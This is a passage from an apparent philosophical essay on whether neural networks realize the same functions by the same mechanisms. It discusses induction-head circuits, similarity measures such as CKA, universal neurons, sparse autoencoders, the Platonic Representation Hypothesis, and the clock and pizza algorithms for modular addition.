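| Two-sided | Heads record the neighbors of every token | The neighbors of the gap with the neighbors of other tokens | Diffusion models |

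Some of these variants are better examples of multiple realization than others. In smeared-key models, a built-in feature of the architecture replaces the previous-token head, but the matching is the same. By Polger and Shapiro's test, this looks more like a corkscrew made of a different metal than a different kind of corkscrew. The diffusion circuit uses different steps, but its function is also somewhat different, because it fills gaps using the text on both sides. When Catruna and Radoi let the model see only the nearby text to the left of the gap, repetition improved its predictions by 2.23 nats, compared with 3.46 for an ordinary model of the same design. The pointer circuit is the best candidate, because it performs the same left-to-right task as the previous-token circuit by moving different information to a different place.

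### Why counting induction heads is not enough

Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by behavior, so finding them everywhere shows only that the behavior is universal, and the circuits behind it could still vary. Tom Lieberum used the same definition to search GPT-2 and the GPT-Neo models, and found likely induction heads in both. His test counts a head as an induction head whether it uses the previous-token circuit or the pointer circuit. Anyone who relied on such counts in an argument from universality would therefore be assuming what they need to show, that heads with the same behavior have the same realizer.

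Olsson and colleagues had a measure that could distinguish the two circuits. From a model's weights, they calculated how strongly each head matches the current token against what previous-token heads have written. In their small attention-only models, this score correlated well with the behavioral score for prefix matching, which is evidence that those models share a circuit as well as a behavior. In a model like GPT-2, a head with a high behavioral score and a low weight-based score would be a candidate for the pointer circuit.

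The contrast between GPT-2 and Anthropic's models supports multiple realization, but not yet the radical version. The two architectures treat position differently, so a defender of local reduction can identify induction with a different circuit in each. To support the radical thesis, researchers would need to find both circuits in networks of one design, or within a single network. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) cites earlier work that found both K-composition and Q-composition in two-layer attention-only transformers. This suggests that the number and type of layers do not determine which circuit forms, though the way each model represents position still may. Researchers could test this directly by training a GPT-2-style model from many seeds and classifying every induction head by its circuit.

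### Formation and recurrence across seeds

Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and models that shared a dataset saw the same text in the same order, so their results provide no evidence about variation between seeds. Several later studies address this.

*Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) found that when induction heads appear can be predicted from the number of training examples processed at once and the length of each. In six combinations of these settings, the timing varied little across three seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found that the heads that stood out in a two-layer model included previous-token heads in the first layer and induction heads in the second, in all four seeds. The previous-token circuit requires both.

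In the diffusion study, Catruna and Radoi examined six trained models, three with two layers and three with three layers. Each had one dominant previous-token head, one dominant next-token head, and four or five induction heads in the following layer. In the two-layer models, deleting either dominant head reduced the benefit of repetition by 1.6 to 2.5 nats, out of a total of under 4. The circuit was organized the same way in every run, although the roles fell to differently numbered heads. This regularity counts against the radical thesis as applied to individuals of one kind, but the models are very small and have no MLPs.

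Studies of training partly explain this regularity. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) breaks the previous-token circuit into five computations, such as attending to the previous token and copying it, and groups them into three subcircuits. It attributes the abrupt change in training to the interaction between these subcircuits. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) describes a minimal transformer by 19 quantities that change during training. Three of them, which together form an induction head, grew much larger than the rest. When the researchers removed the other 16, the induction head formed just as well, or slightly faster. In that setting, training reliably finds one solution, though the task is very simple.

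Attention heads in general recur less reliably. In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) trained each of 26 model configurations from different seeds, 50 times for models with two to eight layers and five times for 12-layer models. They matched every head in one run to the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another run. A similarity of 1 means the two patterns are proportional. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth, and in the deeper models the middle layers were generally the least stable. Lieberum had found the likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo mostly from the middle layers onward, which gives some reason to doubt that results from two-layer models carry over to deeper ones. But Bali and colleagues did not report separate results for induction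 heads.

Their method also compares heads' attention patterns, not the circuits that produce those patterns. On repeated text, a head with the previous-token circuit and a head with the pointer circuit would attend to the same token, so their measured similarity could be very high. High similarity would therefore not establish that two heads share a circuit, just as a high prefix-matching score does not.

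One of their findings bears on the worry that convergence reflects the training procedure. They trained some models with AdamW, a version of the usual optimization method that shrinks weights differently. This made heads in the deeper models considerably more similar across seeds but hardly affected how well the models predicted text. The degree of universality therefore depends partly on a choice that makes little difference to the function.

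### Learning from context in larger models

If the function is in-context learning rather than induction, induction heads are part of the realizer, and the question is how large a part. Olsson and colleagues found heads in their 13-billion-parameter model that pass the test on random tokens but also do more abstract work. One helps translate between English, French and German by attending to the word that comes next in meaning. Another picks out earlier examples of the same category, such as a month followed by an animal, and places about 65 percent of its attention on the right ones. These cases make it plausible that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models. However, Olsson and colleagues could not work out the circuits behind these heads, so it is unclear whether the heads use the same mechanism as those in small models.

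The nearly constant gap of 0.4 nats across model sizes does not settle this either. Large models already predict the 50th token better than small ones do, so improving by the same amount from there may require additional mechanisms. In-context learning could then have partly different realizers in small and large models despite their similar scores.

Later work gives further reason to distinguish several mechanisms. *Beyond Induction Heads* (2025) found that an induction head emerges in a single phase when a model only has to match and copy, but that circuits emerge in several phases when the model must learn the task from examples. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* distinguishes copying text token by token from copying it by meaning, much as a person might copy "windowpane" letter by letter or as a familiar word. If one trained model can copy the same word by either route, that would be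 a candidate for multiple realization at a single moment.

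## Measuring shared representations across whole networks

Curve detectors and induction heads are small parts of large networks, and researchers studied them partly because they are unusually easy to understand. Whether whole networks also share representations is a separate question, which philosophers raised long before researchers began tracing circuits.

### A dispute about stored beliefs

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained one small network to judge sixteen propositions, such as "dogs have fur", true or false, and another to judge the same sixteen plus one more. Both networks store the information that dogs have fur, but each spreads it over all its weights, and the two sets of weights look quite different. The three philosophers argued that the countless networks that could store this proposition need not have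 anything in common at the level of units and weights.

This is close to radical multiple realizability across individuals of one kind. Fodor had taken the lack of a common physical property as support for the autonomy of psychology, but Ramsey and colleagues took it as a threat to the existence of beliefs. On their account, common sense treats a belief as a discrete state that a person can gain or lose on its own and that can cause a particular action. They argued that if human memory works like these networks, nothing in the head fits that description. A functionalist could accept the premise and still resist the conclusion, because functionalists expect one mental state to have many realizers.

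In 2000, Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell proposed that such networks might share the relative distances between their representations. They were mainly answering a related objection by Fodor and Ernest Lepore, who had criticized Paul Churchland's idea of comparing representations by their relative positions in a space of neural activity. Laakso and Cottrell recorded the activity that each input produced in a network's hidden layer, calculated the distance between the activity patterns for every pair of inputs, and correlated one network's distances with another's. Networks trained on the same classification task had similar distances, even with different numbers of hidden units. Townsend (2023) extended this method to compare other structural relations between representations, in networks with a range of configurations.

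The networks share a pattern of distances, whether or not their weights match. This only partly answers Ramsey and colleagues, who wanted to know which state of each network is the belief that dogs have fur, because the pattern belongs to the whole set of inputs.

### Three measures of similarity

Researchers now use many methods derived from this one. A typical comparison starts by running two networks on the same inputs and recording the activity of one layer in each. This produces a table for each network, with a row for every input and a column for every neuron in the layer. The result depends heavily on how the tables are then compared, as three measures illustrate.

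The simplest is the correlation between single neurons, which Li and colleagues used on vision networks. If aᵢ and bᵢ are the activities of two neurons on input i, and ā and b̄ are their averages, the correlation is

r = Σ (aᵢ − ā)(bᵢ − b̄) / √[ Σ (aᵢ − ā)² × Σ (bᵢ − b̄)² ]

The researcher calculates r for every possible partner in the other network and keeps the highest value. The result therefore doesn't depend on the order of the neurons or the overall strength of each neuron's activity.

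Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares relations between inputs instead of neurons. The researcher first subtracts each neuron's average activity. The similarity of inputs i and j in the first network, Kᵢⱼ, is then the sum, over all neurons, of the activity on i times the activity on j. Lᵢⱼ is the same quantity in the second network. In its linear form,

CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Lᵢⱼ² )

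where each sum runs over all pairs of inputs. The result is 1 if the two sets of similarities are proportional. Neuroscientists compare brains with models in much the same way. Kriegeskorte, Mur and Bandettini (2008), in *Representational Similarity Analysis*, point out that comparing a model with brain recordings is hard because someone must decide which unit corresponds to which recorded cell or patch of tissue. A comparison of similarities between inputs avoids that decision.

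The third measure is the overlap of nearest neighbors. For each input i, the researcher lists the k inputs closest to it in the first network (Nᵢ) and in the second (Mᵢ), and counts how many appear on both lists. For n inputs,

overlap = (1/n) Σ |Nᵢ ∩ Mᵢ| / k

A score of 1 means that every input has the same neighbors in both networks, whatever the exact distances.

A small example shows how much the measures can disagree. Suppose a researcher records the activity of a two-neuron layer on four inputs, and the corresponding layer of a second network produces the same four points rotated by 45 degrees.

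| Input | Network 1, neuron 1 | Network 1, neuron 2 | Network 2, neuron 1 | Network 2, neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Q | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
| R | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| S | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The similarity of P and Q is −1 in both networks, the similarity of P and R is 0 in both, and every other pair matches too, so CKA is 1. But no neuron in the first network correlates above 0.71 with any neuron in the second, so even the best match for a neuron accounts for only half of its variation. The mismatch grows with the number of neurons. In a layer of 100 uncorrelated neurons, a rotation can spread each one evenly over all 100, which lowers the best correlation to 0.1 and leaves CKA at 1.

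The next table shows how each score responds when a researcher alters one of two identical networks.

| Alteration | Best single-neuron correlation | CKA | Neighbor overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renumber the neurons | No change | No change | No change |
| Multiply all activity by one positive number | No change | No change | No change |
| Multiply each neuron's activity by a different positive number | No change | Can fall | Can fall |
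| Rotate the activity | Can fall | No change | No change |
| Distort distances but keep each input's nearest neighbors | Can fall | Can fall | No change |

Choosing a measure thus means choosing how fine-grained the comparison will be. *The Topology and Geometry of Neural Representations* (Lin and Kriegeskorte, 2024) describes a similar progression in neuroscience. The geometry of a representation leaves out the roles of individual neurons, and its topology leaves out still more detail.

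It isn't obvious how finely the debate about realizers should distinguish representations. The next layer of a network takes weighted sums of the neurons, so the right weights can undo a rotation, and that layer can get the same information from either version. In this respect a rotated copy is like Polger and Shapiro's corkscrew of a different color, which doesn't count as a different realizer. But each neuron also applies its nonlinear function separately, so a layer generally can't have computed the rotated activity by the same steps. Two rotated copies may therefore have the same realizer for making the information available but different realizers for computing it.

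### Universal neurons in GPT-2

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared language models neuron by neuron, the finest of these levels. They used five copies of GPT-2 small and five of GPT-2 medium. Models of the same size differed only in their random seeds. They ran the models on 100 million tokens of text and correlated each neuron in one copy with every neuron in the other four of the same size.

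With tens of thousands of candidates, even an ordinary neuron may correlate fairly well with one of them. The researchers therefore also calculated each neuron's best correlation with random mixtures of the neurons in a layer, roughly what a rotation produces. They subtracted this baseline from the neuron's best correlation with real neurons, averaged the difference over the four other copies, and called the neuron universal if the result was greater than 0.5. In one copy of GPT-2 medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (about 1.3 percent) met this threshold. The share was 4.16 percent in GPT-2 small and 1.26 percent in Pythia-160M, a model from another family.

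Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold for universality is principled. The one they chose is also demanding, because a neuron with a correlation of 0.8 fails if a random mixture reaches 0.4. Their percentages are therefore not comparable with those of Li and colleagues, who used no such baseline. Still, changing the seed is about the smallest change one can make to a training run, so larger changes would presumably leave even fewer neurons in common.

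A neuron's highest correlation with any neuron in another copy was usually about the same for all four other copies, with an average gap of only 0.05 between the best-matching and worst-matching copy. This is a little surprising if each network has a different selection from a common stock of neurons, since many neurons would then have a close match in some copies and none in others. At the level of individual neurons, the models seem to share a small core, and most of their other neurons have no close counterpart in any other copy.

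The universal neurons are relatively easy to interpret. Some respond to a single word, others to a token's position in the text or to a topic such as medicine. For 18 of the 26 letters, the researchers found a neuron that responds most to the letter by itself and next most to tokens that begin with it. They also worked out how some neurons affect the model's output. For example, one neuron in GPT-2 medium makes predictions less confident but hardly affects their ranking.

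The copies were more alike in how the functions of their neurons vary by layer. In all five copies of GPT-2 medium, neurons that raise the probability of a particular group of tokens become more common after about the middle layer. In the last layers, neurons that lower the probability of such a group largely replace them. Networks can share this pattern even if none of their individual neurons match. Gurnee and colleagues concluded that single neurons are the wrong unit for explaining most of what a network does.

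### Comparing features with sparse autoencoders

One reason is that a neuron in a language model, as in a vision transformer, often responds to several unrelated things. Here too, researchers look for cleaner units with sparse autoencoders. The encoder converts a layer's activity into a much longer list of numbers, called latents, of which only a few are active for any input. The decoder reconstructs the original activity by adding up directions, one for each active latent. Training reduces the reconstruction error, while a penalty or a fixed limit keeps the number of active latents small. Researchers hope each latent will correspond to one feature of the network.

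Unlike distances between activations, these features could be discrete items that two networks share. In 2023, Trenton Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that autoencoders trained on different language models find mostly similar features. Features from different models resembled one another more than they resembled their own models' neurons.

Such a comparison assumes that an autoencoder finds the features that are really there. Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this assumption in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained two autoencoders on the same layer of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, and varied only the autoencoder's seed. Each autoencoder had 32,768 latents. They used an algorithm to pair the latents of one with those of the other to maximize overall similarity, once by encoder weights and once by decoder weights.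 They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity (how closely two directions agree, with a maximum of 1) of at least 0.7.

Only 42 percent of the latents were shared. Even with nine autoencoders, about 35 percent of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the others. For Llama 3 8B, a larger model, two autoencoders with 131,000 latents shared 30 percent. One latent with no match in the second autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, so the unshared latents were not all noise.

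The overlap was greater with fewer latents, longer training, and an older autoencoder design that penalizes activity instead of fixing the number of active latents. Earlier studies had used smaller autoencoders of that older design on GPT-2 and found more than 90 percent of latents shared between seeds. Paulo and Belrose concluded that autoencoders usefully divide up a network's activity but do not produce a complete and universal list of its features.

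Both autoencoders were trained on the same language model, so their disagreement comes from the method and can't reflect a difference between networks. If a researcher testing universality trained one autoencoder on each of two networks and found the same 42 percent overlap, this wouldn't be evidence that the networks differ.

Autoencoders might also produce false agreement. Another team matched features between neighboring layers of the Gemma 2 models, using a public collection of autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose learned from the collection's developers that every autoencoder in it had started from the same random seed, and they suspect that the good matches depend on this. A sound comparison between networks would need several autoencoders for each network, so that researchers could compare the disagreement between networks with the disagreement among autoencoders trained on the same network.

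### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

The boldest claims of convergence rest on coarser measures. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) proposes that networks trained on different kinds of data, for different purposes, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and large models increasingly recover the things that cast them.

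Their first experiment compared 78 vision models on 1,000 photographs, measuring similarity by how much each photograph's ten nearest neighbors overlapped between models. Models that did well on more of 19 other image-classification tasks were more similar to one another than weaker models were. But the weaker models may also have had more varied training. Of the 78 models, 49 shared one small architecture and were trained on 49 different sets of images, some of them artificial. Differences in data, rather than competence, could therefore explain part of the weaker models' disagreement.

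The second experiment compared vision models with language models. The researchers gave 1,024 images from Wikipedia to the vision models and the images' captions to the language models, then measured how often images that were neighbors in a vision model had captions that were neighbors in a language model. For each pair of models, they compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest score. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbors agreed with those of the vision models.

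The highest overlap was about 0.16 out of 1, meaning that an item's ten nearest neighbors in one model included, on average, about 1.6 of its ten nearest neighbors in the other. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 for any given pair of layers, or 0.1 shared neighbors, because each item has 1,023 possible neighbors. Huh and colleagues left open whether the result indicates strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences still to explain.

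They also described an idealized world in which convergence would be exact. Suppose that a model learns to represent things so that the similarity of two items, a and b, equals

log [ P(a, b) / ( P(a) × P(b) ) ]

up to a constant. P(a, b) is the probability that the two occur close together, so the expression is large when they occur together more often than chance would predict. Suppose also that every event in the world produces exactly one image and one sentence, and that each identifies the event uniquely. Then the images occur together exactly as often as the corresponding sentences do. A vision model and a language model of this kind would end up with the same similarities, although neither had seen the other's data. As an illustration, the researchers derived the similarities between colors from how often the colors occur together in images, and separately from language models. Both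 results roughly matched the way people perceive colors.

Real images and sentences don't correspond one to one. No photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech", and few captions mention everything in a picture. Huh and colleagues therefore expect models to converge only as far as their data carry the same information. In support of this, they found that language and vision models agreed more when the captions were longer and more detailed. They also expect less convergence among systems built for one narrow task.

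Even if the hypothesis is true, it bears only indirectly on multiple realization, because a model that predicts text and a model that classifies photographs don't perform the same function. Agreement or disagreement between their representations therefore can't show whether one function has one realizer or several. At most, agreement suggests that models with different functions come to organize their information in a similar way.

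Huh and colleagues predicted that if models share a representation, it should be possible to translate between them without pairs of representations known to come from the same input. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported a method that does this for text embeddings, the lists of numbers with which a model represents a passage. The method learns to convert embeddings from two models into a common intermediate form. The translated embeddings closely resembled the second model's own embeddings of the same passages. This is in one way stronger evidence than a similarity score, because the method matches the two sets of embeddings using only their structure. But the researchers translated only text embeddings, so the result does not show that image and language models share a representation.

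### Recalibrated scores

The evidence for convergence also depends on whether scores from small and large models are comparable. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two ways in which larger models can get higher scores without being more alike. First, CKA is above zero even for two sets of random numbers, and this chance level rises with the number of neurons relative to the number of inputs. Some layers in the comparison had eight times as many neurons as inputs. Second, a researcher who reports the best match among all pairs of layers is more likely to find a high score by chance when the models have more layers.

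Their correction estimates what the whole procedure would produce by chance:

1. Shuffle the captions so that they no longer belong to their images.
2. Repeat the comparison for every pair of layers and record the highest score.
3. Do this many times and find the score, c, that only 5 percent of the results exceed.
4. Replace the original score, s, with (s − c) / (1 − c), or with zero if s is below c.

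The correction lowered the correlation between the capability of the language model and CKA scores between vision and language models from 0.86 to 0.45, but the correlation for nearest-neighbor overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, they agreed more with the vision models on which items are neighbors, but not on how far apart the neighbors are. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighborhoods. They present it as a refinement, since models that shared a complete geometry would also share their neighborhoods.

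*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) objects that this comparison changes two things at once. Neighbor overlap is local and depends only on which items are related, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. The paper adds a measure that is global but depends only on which items are related. For each model, the researchers found the minimum spanning tree, which is the shortest set of links that connects all 1,024 items. They then counted the links that two models had in common. After the same correction, all 204 pairs of vision and language models shared more links than chance would predict, and larger models generally shared more.

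They then gave less weight to a shared neighbor or link if its length differed between the two models. At one moderately strict setting, a 10 percent difference in length reduces the weight to about 39 percent. At this setting, the local score fell to 39 percent of its original value and the global score to 35 percent. Any such requirement has to lower the scores, but the tendency of larger models to match more closely also weakened as the requirement became stricter. You and colleagues conclude that models share relations both locally and globally, but that the distances match much less closely.

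The evidence for global agreement is not fully independent of the evidence for local agreement. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbor, and these links make up at least half of the tree. This overlap may help explain why the tree scores and the neighbor scores had a correlation of 0.97 across the 204 pairs. You and colleagues note that the tree captures only one kind of global structure.

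Other critics question whether agreement between models shows that their representations match reality. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that the evidence is equally consistent with a more modest explanation, in which large datasets may lead models to similar structures just because those structures are useful. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that there is no consensus on what the "Platonic object" would be. These objections matter little for radical multiple realizability, which concerns whether realizers agree, not whether they are accurate. The recalibrated results matter more because they limit the agreement to a coarse grain.

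### Why shared representations do not show a shared algorithm

Gurnee and colleagues distinguish four kinds of universality. Two networks may give the same outputs (functional), compute them by the same steps (algorithmic), contain the same information (representational), or have individual components that do the same specialized job (implementation). CKA and neighbor overlap test representational universality, but the argument against radical multiple realizability requires that networks share the same mechanism.

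Two networks can receive a high similarity score even when they represent different features of their inputs. Suppose that in a set of photographs every animal stands on grass and every vehicle on a road. A network that responds to the shapes of objects and a network that responds only to backgrounds would both separate the animals from the vehicles. The pattern of similarities among the photographs could be nearly the same in both networks, although the one that responds to backgrounds would group a cow on a road with the vehicles. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues argue that mistakenly inferring similar mechanisms from similar representations could explain why studies comparing vision networks with primate brains have reached contradictory results.

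Two networks that represent the same information may use it differently, just as two computer programs can store a list of names in the same format but sort it by different procedures. How a network uses a representation depends on the weights that act on it, and all three measures examine only the activity, so a high score doesn't show that two networks use the same algorithm. A low score is also inconclusive, because one algorithm can operate on differently arranged representations, as when a sorting procedure works on names in different alphabets.

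Model stitching comes closer to testing how networks use their representations. As Huh and colleagues describe it, a researcher connects the early layers of one network to the later layers of another through a simple trained layer. If the combined network performs well, the second network can use what the first computed. In 2015, Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi stitched a network trained on objects to one trained on scenes with good results, and found that early layers were more interchangeable than later ones. But a successful stitch doesn't show that the two networks computed the representation by the same steps, or that their later layers process it the same way.

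To compare algorithms, researchers have to trace what a network does with its representations. They have done this most fully in small networks trained on modular addition, where two apparently different algorithms start from the same circular arrangement of numbers.

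## Modular addition: the clock and pizza algorithms

Modular addition is addition that wraps around, as on a clock. Six hours after 8 o'clock is 2 o'clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 modulo 12. The task suits the debate over multiple realizability because researchers can check a network on every possible input. With a modulus of 59, there are only 3,481 pairs of numbers. Two networks that answer all of them correctly compute the same function. Equal accuracy would not establish this for two image classifiers.

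The network receives two numbers, a and b, as separate tokens. Each number has its own embedding, a list of values that the network learns in training. Nothing in the input indicates that 7 comes after 6. The network gives a score, called a logit, to every possible answer c and predicts the answer with the highest logit.

### Numbers on a circle

In the best-studied solutions, training arranges the embeddings in circles. On any one circle, the number a has the position

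E(a) = (cos(wa), sin(wa)), where w = 2πk/p

Here p is the modulus, and the frequency k is a whole number that sets how far apart consecutive numbers are on the circle. On an ordinary clock, p is 12 and k is 1, so each number is 30 degrees from the next. If k were 5, consecutive numbers would be 150 degrees apart, and the numbers would fill the same 12 places in a different order. A network usually learns several circles with different frequencies, each in its own two dimensions of the embedding.

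On a circle, the wrapping is automatic, because turning through the angle for a and then the angle for b always ends at the position of their modular sum. Networks can use this fact in more than one way.

### The clock algorithm

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113 and worked out its procedure from its weights. They called the procedure Fourier multiplication, and later researchers named it the clock:

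1. The embedding places a and b on a circle.
2. The attention and neuron layers compute the position of the sum, in keeping with two identities from trigonometry: cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb).
3. The output layer compares this position with the position of each possible answer c. It multiplies the matching coordinates and adds the results, which gives the logit cos(w(a+b−c)).
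4. The network adds up the logits from all its circles.

The logit is highest when c is the modular sum, because the cosine of zero is 1. On a single circle with a modulus of 113, the nearest wrong answers still score 0.998. But answers that are neighbors on one circle can lie far apart on another, so summing the cosines from several circles widens the gap between the right answer and the wrong ones.

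The second step must multiply a quantity that depends on a by one that depends on b. A single neuron only adds up its inputs with fixed weights, so it cannot multiply them. An attention head can multiply, because it scales the information it copies from a position by a weight that depends on the tokens.

Nanda and colleagues found five key frequencies in their main network. A sum of five cosine terms of the form above explained 95 percent of the variation in the logits. Removing any one of the key frequencies from the network's output raised its error considerably, while removing everything except the key frequencies cut the error by 70 percent. These interventions show that the network relies on the circles and that the formula's fit is not a coincidence.

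The researchers also followed the network through training. It first memorized the training pairs. The clock circuit then formed gradually, between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while the network kept answering those pairs correctly. On the training pairs, one mechanism therefore replaced another while the function stayed the same, as the radical thesis says can happen within one system over time. But the function over the whole task changed, because the network went from wrong answers to right ones on pairs it had not seen.

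### The pizza algorithm

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained two main networks with a modulus of 59. Model B is a standard one-layer transformer, and they concluded that it uses the clock. Model A is similar, except that its attention is constant: every position always receives the same weight. Its attention therefore cannot multiply, and Zhong and colleagues found that it uses a different procedure, which they called the pizza:

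1. The embedding places a and b on a circle, as before.
2. The network averages the two positions. The midpoint is cos(w(a−b)/2) × (cos(w(a+b)/2), sin(w(a+b)/2)).
3. The next layer doubles the midpoint's angle and keeps its distance from the center, which gives |cos(w(a−b)/2)| × (cos(w(a+b)), sin(w(a+b))).
4. The output layer compares the result with the position of each answer c, which gives the logit |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos(w(a+b−c)).

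All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the center. On a 12-hour clock, for example, the pairs 8 and 6, 9 and 5, and 1 and 1 add up to 2, and their midpoints lie on the line from 1 to 7. The network has to determine which line a midpoint is closest to. The regions around these lines look like pizza slices, with two opposite slices for each answer.

Doubling the angle merges the opposite slices, because two directions 180 degrees apart become 360 degrees apart and so coincide. The network can do this with absolute values. For any angle t,

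|cos(t)| − |sin(t)| ≈ cos(2t)

The two sides are equal at 0, 45 and 90 degrees and fairly close in between. Neurons compute absolute values easily. One neuron outputs x when x is positive, another outputs −x when x is negative, and their sum is |x|. The pizza algorithm therefore needs only absolute values instead of the multiplication required by the clock algorithm.

The two algorithms compute the sum of 8 and 6 differently. On the clock face, 8 is at 240 degrees and 6 is at 180. The clock algorithm adds the angles to get 420 degrees, which is the same as 60 degrees, the position of 2. The pizza algorithm finds the midpoint, which lies at 210 degrees and 0.87 from the center. Doubling 210 also gives 420 degrees, so the answer is again 2, but its score is only 0.87.

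| Numbers to add | Answer | Clock score | Pizza score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 6 | 2 (correct) | 1 | 0.87 |
| 8 and 6 | 1 or 3 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| 1 and 7 | 8 (correct) | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 7 | 7 or 9 | 0.87 | 0 |

### Opposite pairs and parallel pizzas

The last two rows show the weakness of the pizza algorithm. The numbers 1 and 7 are opposite each other on the circle, so their midpoint is the center, and every answer scores zero. The numbers 2 and 8 have the same midpoint, although they add up to 10 while 1 and 7 add up to 8.

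More pizzas of the same kind do not solve this problem on a 12-hour clock. On a circle with an odd frequency, 1 and 7 are still opposite. On a circle with an even frequency, the answers 8 and 2 share a position, so the network cannot distinguish them. An odd modulus such as 59 has only near opposites, so additional circles do help there.

Model A's three main circles have frequencies of 17, 3 and 44. The numbers 1 and 27 are almost opposite each other on the first circle, so the pizza formula gives the correct answer, 28, a score of only 0.0266 there. The closest wrong answers score 0.0265, a difference that very slight noise would erase. The other two circles give 28 scores of 0.53 and 0.34. If all three circles count equally, 28 scores 0.90 in total and the highest-scoring wrong answers, 8 and 48, score 0.82.

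Model A also learned a companion for each main circle, with twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles all the angles, so numbers that are opposite each other on the main circle coincide on the companion. The companion adds

−cos(w(a−b)) cos(w(a+b−c))

to the logit. For 1 and 7 on the 12-hour clock, this gives the correct answer a full score of 1. When a and b are close together the sign reverses, and the companion counts against the correct answer, so it has to carry less weight than the main pizza. With each companion circle isolated, this formula explained about 97 percent of the variation in Model A's logits.

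The companions seem to matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 passes through the data, removing one companion-like circle lowered accuracy from 99.7 to 97.9 percent. Removing the companions from the fully trained Model A lowered accuracy only from 100 to 99.7 percent. Zhong and colleagues conjectured that companions form to compensate for near-opposite pairs, and that weight decay, which shrinks a network's weights during training, later makes the companions less important.

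### Tests that distinguish the two algorithms

Both models give the right answers, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell which algorithm each one uses. Their first measure, gradient symmetricity, compares how a logit responds to small changes in the embedding of a with how it responds to small changes in the embedding of b. The pizza algorithm adds the two embeddings, so the same small change to either one has the same effect, whereas in the clock algorithm the effect of changing one embedding depends on the other.

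Distance irrelevance measures how much the logit of the correct answer depends on the difference between a and b. It is the variation in this logit among pairs with the same difference, averaged over all differences and divided by the variation over all pairs. A value near 0 means that the logit depends almost entirely on the difference, as expected from the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)| in the pizza formula. Zhong and colleagues regarded values below 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm and higher values as typical of the clock algorithm.

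Circle isolation is an intervention. The researchers remove all of the embedding except one or more circles and run the network again.

| Test | Model A (constant attention) | Model B (standard attention) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.37% | 33.36% |
| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with three circles | 91.4% | 100% |

With only one circle, Model A's accuracy fell to 32.8 percent, and it dropped to zero for particular differences between a and b. Model B's accuracy did not depend on the difference. For each of Model A's three main circles taken alone, the pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in the logits, and the clock formula about 75 percent. The 75 percent partly reflects the similarity of the two formulas, which differ by only one factor. On a single circle, each accounts for about 81 percent of the variation in the other.

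These tests vary in strength. Constant attention gives both embeddings the same weight before the neurons process them, so Model A would have nearly symmetric gradients whatever its later layers did. High symmetricity is thus better evidence against the clock than for the pizza, and Zhong and colleagues used it that way. They treated distance irrelevance as the decisive sign of a pizza. The failures at particular differences are also strong evidence, because the pizza algorithm should fail at those differences.

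A network like Model A runs several pizzas in parallel, but circle isolation shows that none of them comes close to performing the task alone. They are therefore better described as parts of one mechanism than as several realizers at a single moment. Zhong and colleagues suggested that some networks may be hybrids, with a clock on some circles and a pizza on others. Even a hybrid would have several realizers at a single moment only if each part could do the whole task.

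### How the middle layer doubles the angle

The formula with two absolute values is only a simple version of the doubling step, and Model A's real circuit involves many more neurons. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, explained how they work together. They studied one-layer transformers with constant attention and a modulus of 59, and found that nearly every neuron works mainly on one circle. Each has its own offset, an angle φ, and the offsets are spread fairly evenly around the circle. The middle layer then works as follows:

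1. Each neuron responds to the midpoint with a strength proportional to cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ), or with zero if that is negative.
2. It adds to the logit of each answer c in proportion to cos(wc + 2φ). The offset in its output is twice the offset in its input.
3. The output layer adds up the contributions of all the neurons.

If there were infinitely many neurons, the sum would be an integral with an exact solution:

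∫ ReLU[cos(w(a+b)/2 + φ)] cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = (2/3) cos(w(a+b−c))

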